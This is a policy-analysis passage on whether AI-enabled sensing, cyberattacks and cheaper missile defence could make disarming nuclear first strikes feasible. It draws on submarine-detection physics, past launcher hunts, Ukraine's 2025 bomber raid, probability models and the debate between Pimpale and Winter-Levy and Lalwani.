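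Sanchez puts space-based sensors in the same class. Radar works through clouds, and a moving submarine leaves a wake that can reach the surface and alter the pattern of waves. City St George's, the London university, presents this as one of several ways submarines could become easier to find. The effect fades when a submarine is deep and slow or the wind is strong, and missile submarines on patrol are usually deep and slow. Stefanick found no evidence that radar satellites could reliably track them across an ocean.

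Sanchez calls the advances shown so far in AI and passive sonar evolutionary rather than revolutionary. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, its strength falls with the square of distance. Software that could recognise a sound half as strong as before would therefore extend detection range by 41 percent, from 10 kilometres to about 14. In Stefanick's example, a full sweep would take 44 days instead of 63. This gain is useful, but the other side could cancel it by halving the sound power its submarines emit.

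Ocean conditions can matter more than either improvement. Off the Chinese island of Hainan, a small change in direction can alter how much sound is lost along the way by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Noise deep in the South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. A program trained on recordings from one place and season may perform poorly in another, and Stefanick knew of no thorough study of how well these programs perform when conditions change.

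Warming water may also shorten sonar ranges. *Climate Change and Military Power* simulated how well sound travels in six ocean areas, comparing 1970–1999 with 2070–2099. In the simulations, detection became much harder in the middle latitudes of the North Atlantic and moderately harder in the Greenland Sea, the Sea of Japan and the Philippine Sea, but changed little near Tenerife or in the South China Sea. The results hold only if everything else stays the same, and much of the effect may come too late to matter for submarines now in service.

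Sanchez bases his judgement of AI on unclassified research, so he can't rule out a breakthrough that a navy would have good reason to hide. His case is stronger for magnetic and laser detection, which are limited by how quickly the signal weakens, because secret research can't change that physical limit.

### Why better sensors may protect submarines

Stefanick argues that better undersea sensors are more likely to make missile submarines safer than less safe, because a submarine's owner can also use them to find the vessels hunting it. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", seas close to home that they defend with aircraft, ships and mines. There they can connect sensors to the shore by cable and repair them easily. They can also use noisy active sonar without worrying that it will give them away, while an American submarine in the same waters has to stay quiet.

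The longer an attack submarine searches, the more likely it is to find a missile submarine, but also the more likely it is to pass one of the owner's sensors. If it encounters sensors three times as often as missile submarines, the owner has a 75 percent chance of detecting it before it finds one. Adding sensors improves the owner's odds. A missile submarine that is already being followed can also help by sailing past a friendly sensor, which may then hear the attack submarine behind it.

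A submarine's owner can record its home waters all year and knows which sounds came from its own vessels, so it has better data than an adversary for training AI software. AI could also generate false submarine noises, but Stefanick expects only a modest benefit because playing a recording of a real submarine through an underwater loudspeaker already works fairly well.

The best reply to his argument is that drones could make searching cheap. A hundred searchers would change the result of his example, and an attacker might one day afford thousands. Stefanick considered this and saw two obstacles, endurance and communication. According to a Chinese study, a large underwater drone with a new power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h, so it would run out of energy in about 12 days. To follow a submarine for longer, it would have to hand over to another drone wherever the submarine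 was. If drones can signal each other over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million km² of ocean would take about 100,000 of them, and a signal loud enough to travel that far would probably alert the submarine.

This calculation is convincing for the open ocean, but less so for a chokepoint or the water outside a naval base, where a few drones could cover the whole route. The submarine's owner could sweep the route for intruders before each departure, which is easier close to home. But it would have to do so for years, while the attacker might need only one unguarded departure to start following a submarine.

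### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

Other researchers expect submarines to become harder to hide. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University study by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, forecasts that the oceans are at least likely, and from some perspectives very likely, to become transparent by the 2050s. They expected better ways of hiding to lower the probability of detection only from very likely to likely. They also expected chokepoints to lose much of their importance, since a navy that can detect submarines everywhere has less need to watch narrow passages.

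Unlike Sanchez, they looked at broad areas of science instead of particular devices, and used Intelfuze, a program that helps intelligence analysts turn uncertain evidence into probabilities. This method allows for future inventions, which a survey of existing sensors can't do. But the forecast is hard to check because it doesn't depend on any particular sensor reaching a particular range.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Stefanick makes his claim for the next 20 years "and beyond", which takes him to about 2045, while the Australian forecast is for the 2050s, so both could be right if the decisive advances came late. They mainly disagree about whether to expect a large improvement before anyone can say what would cause it. The physical estimates are the better guide for decisions about this decade's forces, but a government ordering submarines that will still be at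 sea in the 2060s has more reason to worry about the Australian forecast.

David Stupples expects the change sooner. According to Asia Times, he thinks AI and continuous learning could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies.

Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, in the *South China Morning Post*, reports on a Chinese paper of August 2025 that described an AI system that would leave a submarine a 5 percent chance of escape. Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, led the team behind the paper. The system combines measurements of the water's temperature and saltiness with data from radar, underwater sensors and sonar buoys dropped by helicopters.

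DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that the system located the target in about 95 percent of computer simulations, and the 5 percent figure is the remainder. Such a simulation can show that the software makes good use of its sensors if the sea and the submarine behave as the programmers assumed, but not that a real sea or crew would behave that way.

The number also doesn't measure how often the helicopters are sent to the right place. Buoys cover a small area, so a navy normally drops them where it already suspects a submarine. If it chose the right area one time in ten, a system that then worked 95 percent of the time would find the submarine in 9.5 percent of attempts. According to Asia Times, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute in London said the claimed result would require several layers of connected sensors and presumably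 a lot of data on how the target vessels sound. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but a fully networked system seemed optimistic for now.

### American, Russian and Chinese submarines

American missile submarines are the hardest to find. They are probably the quietest in the world, and they can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Searching an area ten times as large as the one in Stefanick's example would take ten times as long, so ten hunters would need about five years to reach a 95 percent chance of finding each submarine. The hunters would also have to hear the submarine from 10 kilometres away, which is doubtful. Stefanick considers American submarines at sea essentially invulnerable now, and probably for the next 20 years and beyond. They are most vulnerable between port and deep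 water, where the US Navy already escorts them.

Russia's submarines are more exposed because they patrol smaller areas, mainly the Barents and Kara Seas in the north and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. Since Finland joined NATO, the northern bases have been within 200 kilometres of the alliance's territory. But Russia's newest missile submarines may be nearly as quiet as American ones, and growing ship traffic in the Barents Sea adds noise that helps hide them. Russia has been installing seabed sonar under a project called Harmony. A Russian design bureau also advertises a drone with a range of 1,400 kilometres that can imitate a submarine, but nobody outside Russia can confirm how well the sonar or the drone works.

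The American threat to these submarines has shrunk since the Cold War. In 1986 the US Navy said publicly that in a war it would attack Soviet missile submarines in their home waters. It had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in 2022. Sending ten into Russian waters and ten into Chinese waters, as in Stefanick's example, would use 40 percent of the 2022 force.

China's missile submarines are probably the easiest of the three to find, although the evidence is mixed. In 2009 US naval intelligence rated the Jin class easier to detect than Russia's Akula attack submarines. Some Chinese sources claimed the Jin was about as quiet as the American Los Angeles class. Newer versions of the Jin are probably quieter. DW says foreign sensors can easily locate Chinese submarines in the shallow water near Hainan. That may be true as they leave port, but they are harder to hear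 once they have dived, because sound usually travels less well in shallow water.

China also has the most room to improve. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission that the country was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea power since the Cold War. In a crisis over Taiwan, the safety of China's missile submarines would also depend partly on how the United States used its attack submarines. It would want them to sink invasion ships and protect aircraft carriers, so few might be left to look for missile submarines.

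### Hunting mobile launchers

Control of the air matters more on land than at sea, because an attacker that can fly over a country can keep watching a road and bomb what it finds there. But it may not be enough to find and destroy mobile launchers. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies controlled the air and flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers, while Iraq fired nearly 90 missiles. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned afterwards, found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher.

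The 1991 hunt for Iraq's mobile launchers failed mostly after the initial detection. Aircrews often saw the flash of a launch, but by the time they arrived the crew had driven off or hidden the vehicle, sometimes under a bridge. A launcher that leaves immediately at 60 km/h could be anywhere within a 10 km radius after ten minutes, an area of 314 km², and the aircraft of the time could not quickly search that much desert at night. Iraq also used decoys good enough to fool pilots. The campaign may still have reduced the number of launches by forcing crews to spend more time hiding.

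Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors had made mobile launchers easier to find. They calculated the share of North Korea's road network that American and allied radar satellites and drones could watch, and concluded that the launchers were much more exposed than most people assumed. The satellites would not need control of the air, but the drones would see far more if they could fly over North Korea, because mountains block the view from outside.

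Their calculation was for North Korea, a small country. China is about 80 times as large and Russia about 140 times, and both have strong air defences. The calculation also shows only what the sensors could see, not what analysts or software would recognise in time.

The wars with Iran are a more recent test. In June 2025 Israel gained control of the air over western Iran within days and kept aircraft and drones over Iran's launch areas. By the end of the twelve-day war, the Israeli military said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers. Iran's salvos had become smaller, but it was still firing on the last day. The United States and Israel attacked again in 2026, once more with control of the air. Iran again kept firing, and public estimates of how many launchers survived have varied widely.

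This is a much better record than in 1991, and faster image processing may be one reason. But the published evidence can't separate AI's effect from that of armed drones overhead, agents inside Iran, or bombs that blocked tunnel entrances and trapped launchers without destroying them. Israel also had days to work, which an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would not have.

The United States keeps its land-based long-range missiles in fixed silos, so it has no mobile launchers for them. Russian launchers can disperse into very large forests, where trees block the view of many sensors, and Chinese launchers can use an extensive network of tunnels. An attacker would have to watch either country mainly from space, because it could not count on flying drones over the launchers as Israel did. Launchers could move in the gaps between satellite passes. More satellites would shorten those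 gaps, so Russian and Chinese launchers are more likely than submarines at sea to become easier to find in the next few years.

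## How effective a disarming strike would have to be

A state that wants to disarm a nuclear rival has to destroy almost every weapon, because a single surviving weapon might destroy a city. How close it can come to destroying them all depends on how many weapons the rival has, whether they would fail separately or together, and whether missile defences could stop any that survive.

### Why finding most of a force is not enough

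Suppose a rival has N launchers. The attacker locates each one with probability d and, having located it, destroys it with probability k, so it destroys any given launcher with probability dk. On average, N(1 − dk) launchers survive. If the launchers' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is (dk)^N.

With d and k both at 95 percent, dk is about 90 percent:

| Launchers | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
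|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 36% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.004% |

To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker could afford to fail against only about one launcher in 950.

Firing more weapons helps only against launchers the attacker has found. Firing two weapons at each one would raise k from 95 to 99.75 percent, but about five of the 100 launchers would still survive, nearly all because the attacker never found them. The chance of destroying the whole force would still be only about 0.5 percent.

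Submarines are fewer, but each carries far more. According to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, one Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. If five such submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one survives. The average number of surviving warheads is 25, but the attacker would most likely face none, and otherwise would face 100 or more.

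### The attack on Russia's bombers

Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 is the closest recent equivalent to a counterforce strike on a nuclear power. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled small drones carrying ordinary explosives into Russia in lorries and launched them close to the airfields. The SBU said that it had used 117 drones, hit 41 aircraft and disabled about a third of Russia's cruise-missile bombers.

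Independent counts are lower. Analysts who studied satellite images found roughly a dozen aircraft destroyed or badly damaged at Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the Arctic. Two American officials told Reuters the drones had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

AI seems to have played a supporting role. Pilots in Ukraine flew the drones over Russian mobile-phone networks, and the SBU said that software took over along a planned route if a drone lost its signal. According to Ukrainian accounts, the software was trained on old Soviet bombers in a museum to recognise their weak points. Nobody outside Ukraine has confirmed how many drones relied on the software.

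The attack mostly tested k, because d was close to 1. Anyone with commercial satellite images can find bombers standing in the open at a known airfield. Ukraine still destroyed only about one aircraft for every ten drones it said it had used. The damage will last because Russia no longer builds either of the bomber types it lost. But by Ukraine's figures, about two-thirds of the cruise-missile bombers escaped, and the attack didn't touch Russia's silos, mobile launchers or submarines.

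A similar attack is unlikely to work as well against hidden or hardened forces. Weapons launched from lorries can't reach a submarine on patrol, and the few kilograms of explosive that wreck an aircraft would not damage a missile silo. The SBU also spent about 18 months preparing, and a few hours' warning would have let Russian crews fly their bombers elsewhere. Wohlstetter had found the same vulnerability to surprise attack in American bombers 70 years earlier.

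### Weapons that fail together

The formula (dk)^N assumes that launchers survive or fail independently, but one successful attack on a shared communications network could disable many at once. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of cutting every link that carries the order to retaliate. If that fails, it has to destroy each of the 100 launchers separately, as before. The average number of launchers able to fire drops only from about ten to seven, but the chance that none can fire rises from 0.004 percent to 30 percent.

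Shared failures can also hurt the attacker, especially if it uses the same software to find every launcher. Two programs might each find an average of 95 of a rival's 100 launchers. The first misses launchers at random, so its chance of finding all 100 is 0.6 percent. The second finds all 100 on 19 days out of 20 and none on the other day, perhaps because the rival has started using a new kind of camouflage. The second program is far more useful for a disarming strike, but it carries a 5 percent risk of leaving the rival's whole force intact. A government that knows only the average can't tell which program it has.

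Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed nuclear command and control networks on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Winter-Levy thought cyberattacks were the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and also the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 separate systems. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon.

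An attacker would probably need access to the rival's network long before the strike, and the rival might discover that access and treat it as the start of an attack. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network. Winter-Levy suggested that a cyberattack might be more useful for delaying retaliation while other weapons destroyed the rival's forces.

Backups reduce the risk of total failure. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of cutting each of three independent links, it has less than a 3 percent chance of cutting all three. If the links share a software flaw, though, the chance of losing all three could be close to 30 percent. Some backups need no link. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called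 Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

### What missile defence adds

Missile defence gives the attacker a second chance to stop the weapons it failed to destroy. If the defence faces W warheads and stops each independently with probability r, W(1 − r) get through on average, and the chance that none does is r^W. Against 100 warheads, a defence that stops 90 percent lets ten through on average. One that stops 99 percent lets one through on average and has a 37 percent chance of stopping them all.

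Kent and Thaler worried that nationwide defences might stop the few missiles a first strike had missed. If each of the 100 launchers in the earlier example carries one warhead, the first strike alone leaves about ten warheads, and a defence that stops 90 percent of warheads would alone let about ten through. Together they let about one through, and the chance that none gets through is 38 percent.

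No country has a defence that good. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, at bases in Alaska and California. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the policy researcher Govind Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance to 96 percent, if the failures are independent, but the United States would run out after 11 warheads. If it fired one at each warhead instead, the 44 interceptors would stop about 24 of the 100 warheads from one Russian submarine.

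Decoys make interception even harder. After a missile's engines burn out, it releases its warheads and any decoys, which coast through space together for 30 to 45 minutes. With no air to slow it, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Suppose ten warheads arrive with ten decoys each, and the defence has 44 interceptors. If the defence could recognise the warheads, it could fire four interceptors at each, and on average fewer than one warhead would get through. If it can't, it has 110 possible targets, and about eight warheads get through.

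Once the atmosphere slows the decoys, the defence can tell which objects are warheads, but by then it has about 30 seconds left and can protect only a small area. It could instead hit the missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything, but for modern solid-fuel missiles that leaves less than three minutes.

AI might help to tell warheads from decoys by combining readings from many sensors. Winter-Levy objects that the software would have to learn from the rival's missile tests, which the rival can stage to mislead it. Pimpale suggests instead hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would nudge a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. Neither method has worked in a realistic test. War on the Rocks notes that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about 70 years without once showing that it could stop a long-range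 missile under the conditions of a real nuclear attack.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the whole United States against every kind of missile, from any country. The first stage of the programme, now called Golden Dome, has a narrower aim. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said this stage would deter an attack by a "rogue nation" or a "decapitation" strike, an attempt to kill a country's leaders before they can respond. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, the first stage is due by 2028, and a second stage with newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, is due by 2035.

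The 2028 version of Golden Dome may not add much. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that it could consist of the existing interceptors in Alaska with a few alterations, plus shorter-range defences and extra protection for Washington and the headquarters that commands American nuclear forces.

Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system broadly matching Trump's order. Guetlein replied that he was building a different system.

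More than 60 percent of CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate for Golden Dome would pay for 7,800 interceptors in orbit. Together they could engage only ten missiles at once, according to CBO's explanation quoted in TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. An interceptor has to be near the launch site when the missile takes off, but satellites in low orbit never stay over one place, so most of them would be somewhere else. Air resistance would also bring each one down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000. CBO concluded that Russia or China could still overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have.

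Funding is uncertain. The administration asked for $17.1 billion for 2027 through a separate budget bill, but in November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offered $9.4 billion. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) notes that this was only a committee proposal and that temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December.

The orbital interceptors are the least certain part. Twelve companies won contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop prototypes, with tests in orbit due by 2028. The Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and four other firms from parts of the competition, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in The Insider's *SpaceX исключили из конкурса на разработку одного из ключевых компонентов системы ПРО*. Guetlein has said he will abandon the interceptors if they cost too much.

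### Pimpale's cost argument

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that high costs, more than the laws of physics, have prevented disarming strikes, and that AI could bring those costs down by the mid-2030s. He lists six requirements for a successful strike:

| Requirement | What has made it hard | What AI-assisted research might provide |
|---|---|---|
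| Prevent launch on warning | The rival can fire before the first warhead lands | Faster-arriving missiles; cyberattacks that confuse warning systems |
| Destroy submarines | They are hard to find and follow | Radar and laser satellites; underwater drones |
| Destroy mobile launchers | They keep moving | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy silos | Each needs an almost direct hit | More accurate missiles |
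| Stop surviving missiles | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Fallout could kill tens of millions | Accurate low-yield warheads that might kill tens of thousands |

The requirements are not equally strict, because missile defence can make up for failures in the three rows above it. Pimpale therefore considers it the part that makes the rest workable. He admits that stopping an undamaged arsenal would probably remain implausible, but thinks a defence could stop the few dozen missiles left after a first strike.

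He also thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest kind of disarming strike. Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, so the attacker would know where nearly everything was except a handful of submarines. If three submarines were at sea and the attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each, it would have an 86 percent chance of destroying all three. It would still have to hit the silos and garrisons before they could fire.

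The economic part of Pimpale's argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale argues that a country with a large AI lead could cut its own costs while its rival's stayed the same. If its interceptors fell to $100,000 each, it would spend a tenth as much as the attacker.

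That example requires the interceptor's price to fall a hundredfold, but he forecasts a fall of about tenfold. A tenfold fall would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

His evidence for the fall in costs comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. He expects AI to automate most of this work. But even if both costs disappeared, 31 to 51 percent of the spending would remain, so the total would fall by only a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching the rockets by 70 to 80 percent.

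Pimpale replies that component prices also include a lot of office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over few units. This makes a large fall in component prices plausible, but testing often requires physical experiments, which he accepts would limit how much AI could speed up the work.

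Some costs would hardly fall. Pimpale expects the price of an American ground-based interceptor to drop from $70 million to about $3 million, but each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. With one silo per interceptor, the total would fall less than fourfold, from $91 million to about $24 million. He suggests that several interceptors could share a silo.

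He thinks 100,000 interceptors in orbit might cost about $20 billion, or $200,000 each including launch. CBO's figure is $22 million each, 110 times as much. A large part of the gap comes from his starting point, a 1988 production estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, a system the United States never built. If AI cut the cost of CBO's interceptors to a tenth, they would still cost 11 times as much as his.

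Keeping up with a rival that builds more missiles would also be expensive under CBO's design, which needs about 780 interceptors for every missile launched at the same time. If that ratio holds for larger attacks, each extra missile would require another $17 billion of interceptors at CBO's price, or about $160 million at Pimpale's. The missile itself would cost the rival much less than either figure if its price were close to the $1 million in Pimpale's example.

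A successful first strike would change this comparison. If it destroyed nine of every ten extra missiles, the rival would have to build ten to have one left to fire. At Pimpale's interceptor price, the two sides would break even if a missile cost about $16 million, before counting what the attacker spent on destroying the other nine. At a tenth of CBO's price, they would break even if a missile cost about $170 million. So AI could reverse the cost-exchange ratio, but only if interceptors became nearly as cheap as Pimpale expects and the first strike already worked well.

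### Why deterrence may hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect most nuclear states to keep the ability to retaliate, although they agree that AI will make some weapons easier to find. They doubt a disarming strike would work mainly because the attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos together, on its first attempt and without a full rehearsal.

Without rehearsing a disarming strike, an attacker would find it hard to show that the strike was highly reliable. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, its owner needs about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure. An attacker could test its missiles on its own ranges and its search software on its own submarines. It could also practise tracking the rival's launchers in peacetime, but it would have no record of the launchers it failed to detect. Lalwani asks whether a president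 told that an AI system had found every Chinese nuclear weapon would be sure enough to attack.

The rival would also respond, and many of its options are cheap. It could put nets over roads, drive its launchers faster or build decoys. Suppose it adds 100 convincing decoys to its 100 launchers, and the attacker has only 100 weapons. Even if the attacker finds 95 percent of the vehicles, it will aim about half its weapons at decoys, and about 52 real launchers will survive instead of ten. To get back to ten, the attacker would need nearly twice as many weapons or a way to recognise the decoys.

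In a crisis, the rival could also shoot down satellites and move its launchers while the attacker couldn't see them. It could avoid missile defences, for example by smuggling nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance, as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon would make much difference, because it can reach only coastal targets, which a defender could protect with sonar and ordinary torpedoes.

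These measures create new risks. Winter-Levy points out that launchers driven faster will have more accidents. If leaders fear losing contact with their forces, they may let lower-ranking officers decide whether to launch, which makes unauthorised use more likely. Deterrence could survive, but the result would be an expensive and more accident-prone arms race.

Winter-Levy describes a dispute over whether an imperfect strike would be worth making. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", long the policy of the US government, see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. They have a point about the scale of the harm, but to obtain that benefit a leader would have to start a nuclear war and trust the estimate that only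 two cities would be lost. The argument for damage limitation is strongest when the leader already thinks that the rival is about to attack.

Pimpale and his critics differ most over speed. He accepts that a rival could respond with decoys and other countermeasures, but thinks the side with better AI could defeat each one faster than the rival could invent the next. He estimates that an effective missile defence would take three to five years to build once AI was good enough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the outcome depends on whether one side's AI advances faster than the other can adapt. They expect governments to adopt new systems slowly even if the technology improves suddenly, but say a very fast advance could leave a state temporarily exposed.

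The cheap countermeasures support Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument, because a weaker state doesn't need advanced AI to build a decoy. Pimpale's warning is more persuasive for a small arsenal, where the attacker has fewer weapons to find and fewer survivors to intercept. Against ten launchers instead of 100, the strike in the first table has about a one-in-three chance of complete success.

### Forces that take decades to replace

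A state can't adapt its main nuclear forces as quickly as it can put up nets. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives American examples. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031, and expects to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take about ten years.

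These schedules assume that planners can foresee roughly what science will make possible during a weapon's lifetime. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, doubt that planners still can. They calculate that at the 1994–2016 rate of progress, programs that predict protein shapes would not have reached their present accuracy until the 2070s. AlphaFold, an AI system, reached it decades sooner. A similar jump in submarine detection could come while a new submarine was still under construction. However, protein prediction was a favourable case for AI because researchers had a large public collection of known structures to train on, whereas no navy publishes recordings of its missile submarines.

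The slow schedule matters less if a navy can protect an old submarine by other means. The navy can change patrol routes, add escorts or deploy decoys within months or a few years, but it can't easily make an existing hull much quieter. In a large fleet of one design, a method that finds one submarine may find them all.

Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy, so that one breakthrough could not defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

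## What each side assumes about capabilities it cannot see

A government knows roughly where its own submarines are, but not whether its rival knows too. It bases its purchases, alert levels and crisis plans on a guess, and the danger depends on how that guess compares with the truth.

### Four combinations of belief and fact

Suppose A doesn't know whether B can locate A's hidden forces well enough to destroy most of them. A still has to act on one belief or the other.

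| | B can locate A's forces | B cannot locate them |
|---|---|---|
| **A believes that B can** | Known vulnerability: A looks for a remedy, and may plan to fire early until it has one | False vulnerability: A disperses its forces, builds more or prepares to launch on warning, all against a threat that does not exist |
| **A believes that B cannot** | Unnoticed vulnerability: A leaves its forces exposed, and B may feel tempted | Justified confidence: A can afford to wait in a crisis |

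If A knows that B can find its force, the situation is dangerous, but A has a reason to spend money on a remedy. The safest of the four cases is when A correctly believes that B can't find its force, provided that B also knows its search would fail. If B trusts faulty software, it may attack a force that it can't find.

A state's mistaken belief that its nuclear forces are vulnerable can start an arms race by itself. Suppose state A wants 40 warheads to survive a first strike by state B. If A expects 80 percent to survive, it needs 50. If it comes to believe that only 20 percent would survive, it will think it needs 200. But if the old estimate was right, 160 of those would survive, and B would face four times as much retaliation as before. The former American arms-control negotiator Rose Gottemoeller (2021) notes in *The Standstill Conundrum* that Britain and France have kept small arsenals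 because they were confident they could retaliate. A government that lost this confidence would have a reason to build more warheads.

A might also send its mobile launchers out of their garrisons. This can protect them, but *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green 2015) shows that it can also expose them. A large launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, which may talk to each other by radio. If B listens to enough patrols, it can map the routes and launch sites. Launchers that go on patrol to escape an imaginary satellite search may therefore become easier to find through their radio signals. If A instead prepares to launch on warning, a false alarm could lead it to fire weapons that would have survived a real attack.

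A vulnerability causes less alarm when the vulnerable side has not noticed it. B would suffer little retaliation if it struck first, but A is calm and gives B no reason to expect an attack. Even if a 20 percent chance of attack would be enough to make B strike first, B prefers to wait when it sees only a 2 percent chance.

B knows its advantage may not last, because A might discover the weakness and correct it. B therefore has a motive to attack or demand concessions while it still can. A thinks it is safe and may refuse any demands. If A then discovers its vulnerability during a crisis, it has no time to build quieter submarines and is left with only quick, alarming remedies such as dispersal and launch on warning.

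### American tracking of Soviet forces

The Soviet Union's missile submarines were probably in this position for part of the Cold War. Long and Green describe how the US Navy tracked them. At a certain depth, differences in temperature and pressure bend sound back and forth, so it travels far with little loss. SOSUS, a network of American underwater microphones, used this effect to detect submarines hundreds of miles away. It gave only a rough position, so the Navy sent aircraft and attack submarines to find the target.

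Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. American submarines could wait there, and some followed a missile submarine for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, at least three American submarines collided with the ones they were following. A collision strongly suggested to the Soviet Navy that the submarine had been followed, but it didn't show how many others were being followed.

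Outside experts knew little about the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it "inconceivable" that anyone could secretly follow a whole fleet for long. The Navy had good reason to let people think so, because if the Soviet Union learned of the tracking, it could build quieter submarines. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that a spy ring eventually told the Soviets about the tracking, and that the United States needed years to recover part of the capability it then lost.

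Longer-range missiles allowed Soviet submarines to stay in defended waters near home. The Americans adapted by towing very long sonar arrays behind ships and using sensors they could deploy quickly. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt comfortable that the United States could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

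This history shows that a government can overestimate the safety of its submarines for years. It is a weak test of whether such a mistake tempts a rival to attack, because losing every submarine would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. During the 1960s it built many more missiles in hardened silos and learned to launch them within minutes in a crisis. Long and Green take no position on whether a full American strike would ever have worked.

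The evidence on mobile missiles is weaker than the evidence on submarines. In July 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. A declassified history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, gives the goal as destroying at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet force. The goal doesn't show what the programme achieved, and censors blacked out two pages on the agency's contribution. The political scientist Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, expected critics to object to how often Long and Green wrote "likely" or "could have". That objection is fair for mobile missiles, but for submarines they had the collisions and a fleet commander's testimony as evidence.

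### Should a government assume the worst?

If submarines that experts thought safe were not, it may seem wise for every government to assume that its rival can find its forces. The argument has four premises:

1. A cannot rule out that B has a secret way of finding its forces.
2. If A wrongly assumes that it is safe, it may lose its deterrent. If it wrongly assumes that it is exposed, it only wastes money.
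3. Precautions would protect A's forces if the threat were real.
4. Precautions would do no harm if the threat were not real.

A should therefore take precautions.

A can't rule out that B has a secret capability, and B's silence is almost no evidence either way. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B has one, and that a state with such a capability would keep quiet about it nine times out of ten. B's silence should then lower A's estimate only to about 18 percent. But A can reasonably give some secret methods a low probability because they would have to overcome known physical limits, such as the rapid weakening of a submarine's magnetic signal with distance.

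Not every precaution will protect A's forces, because A may not know how B finds them. Camouflage nets, for example, don't help a launcher that B locates by its radio signals.

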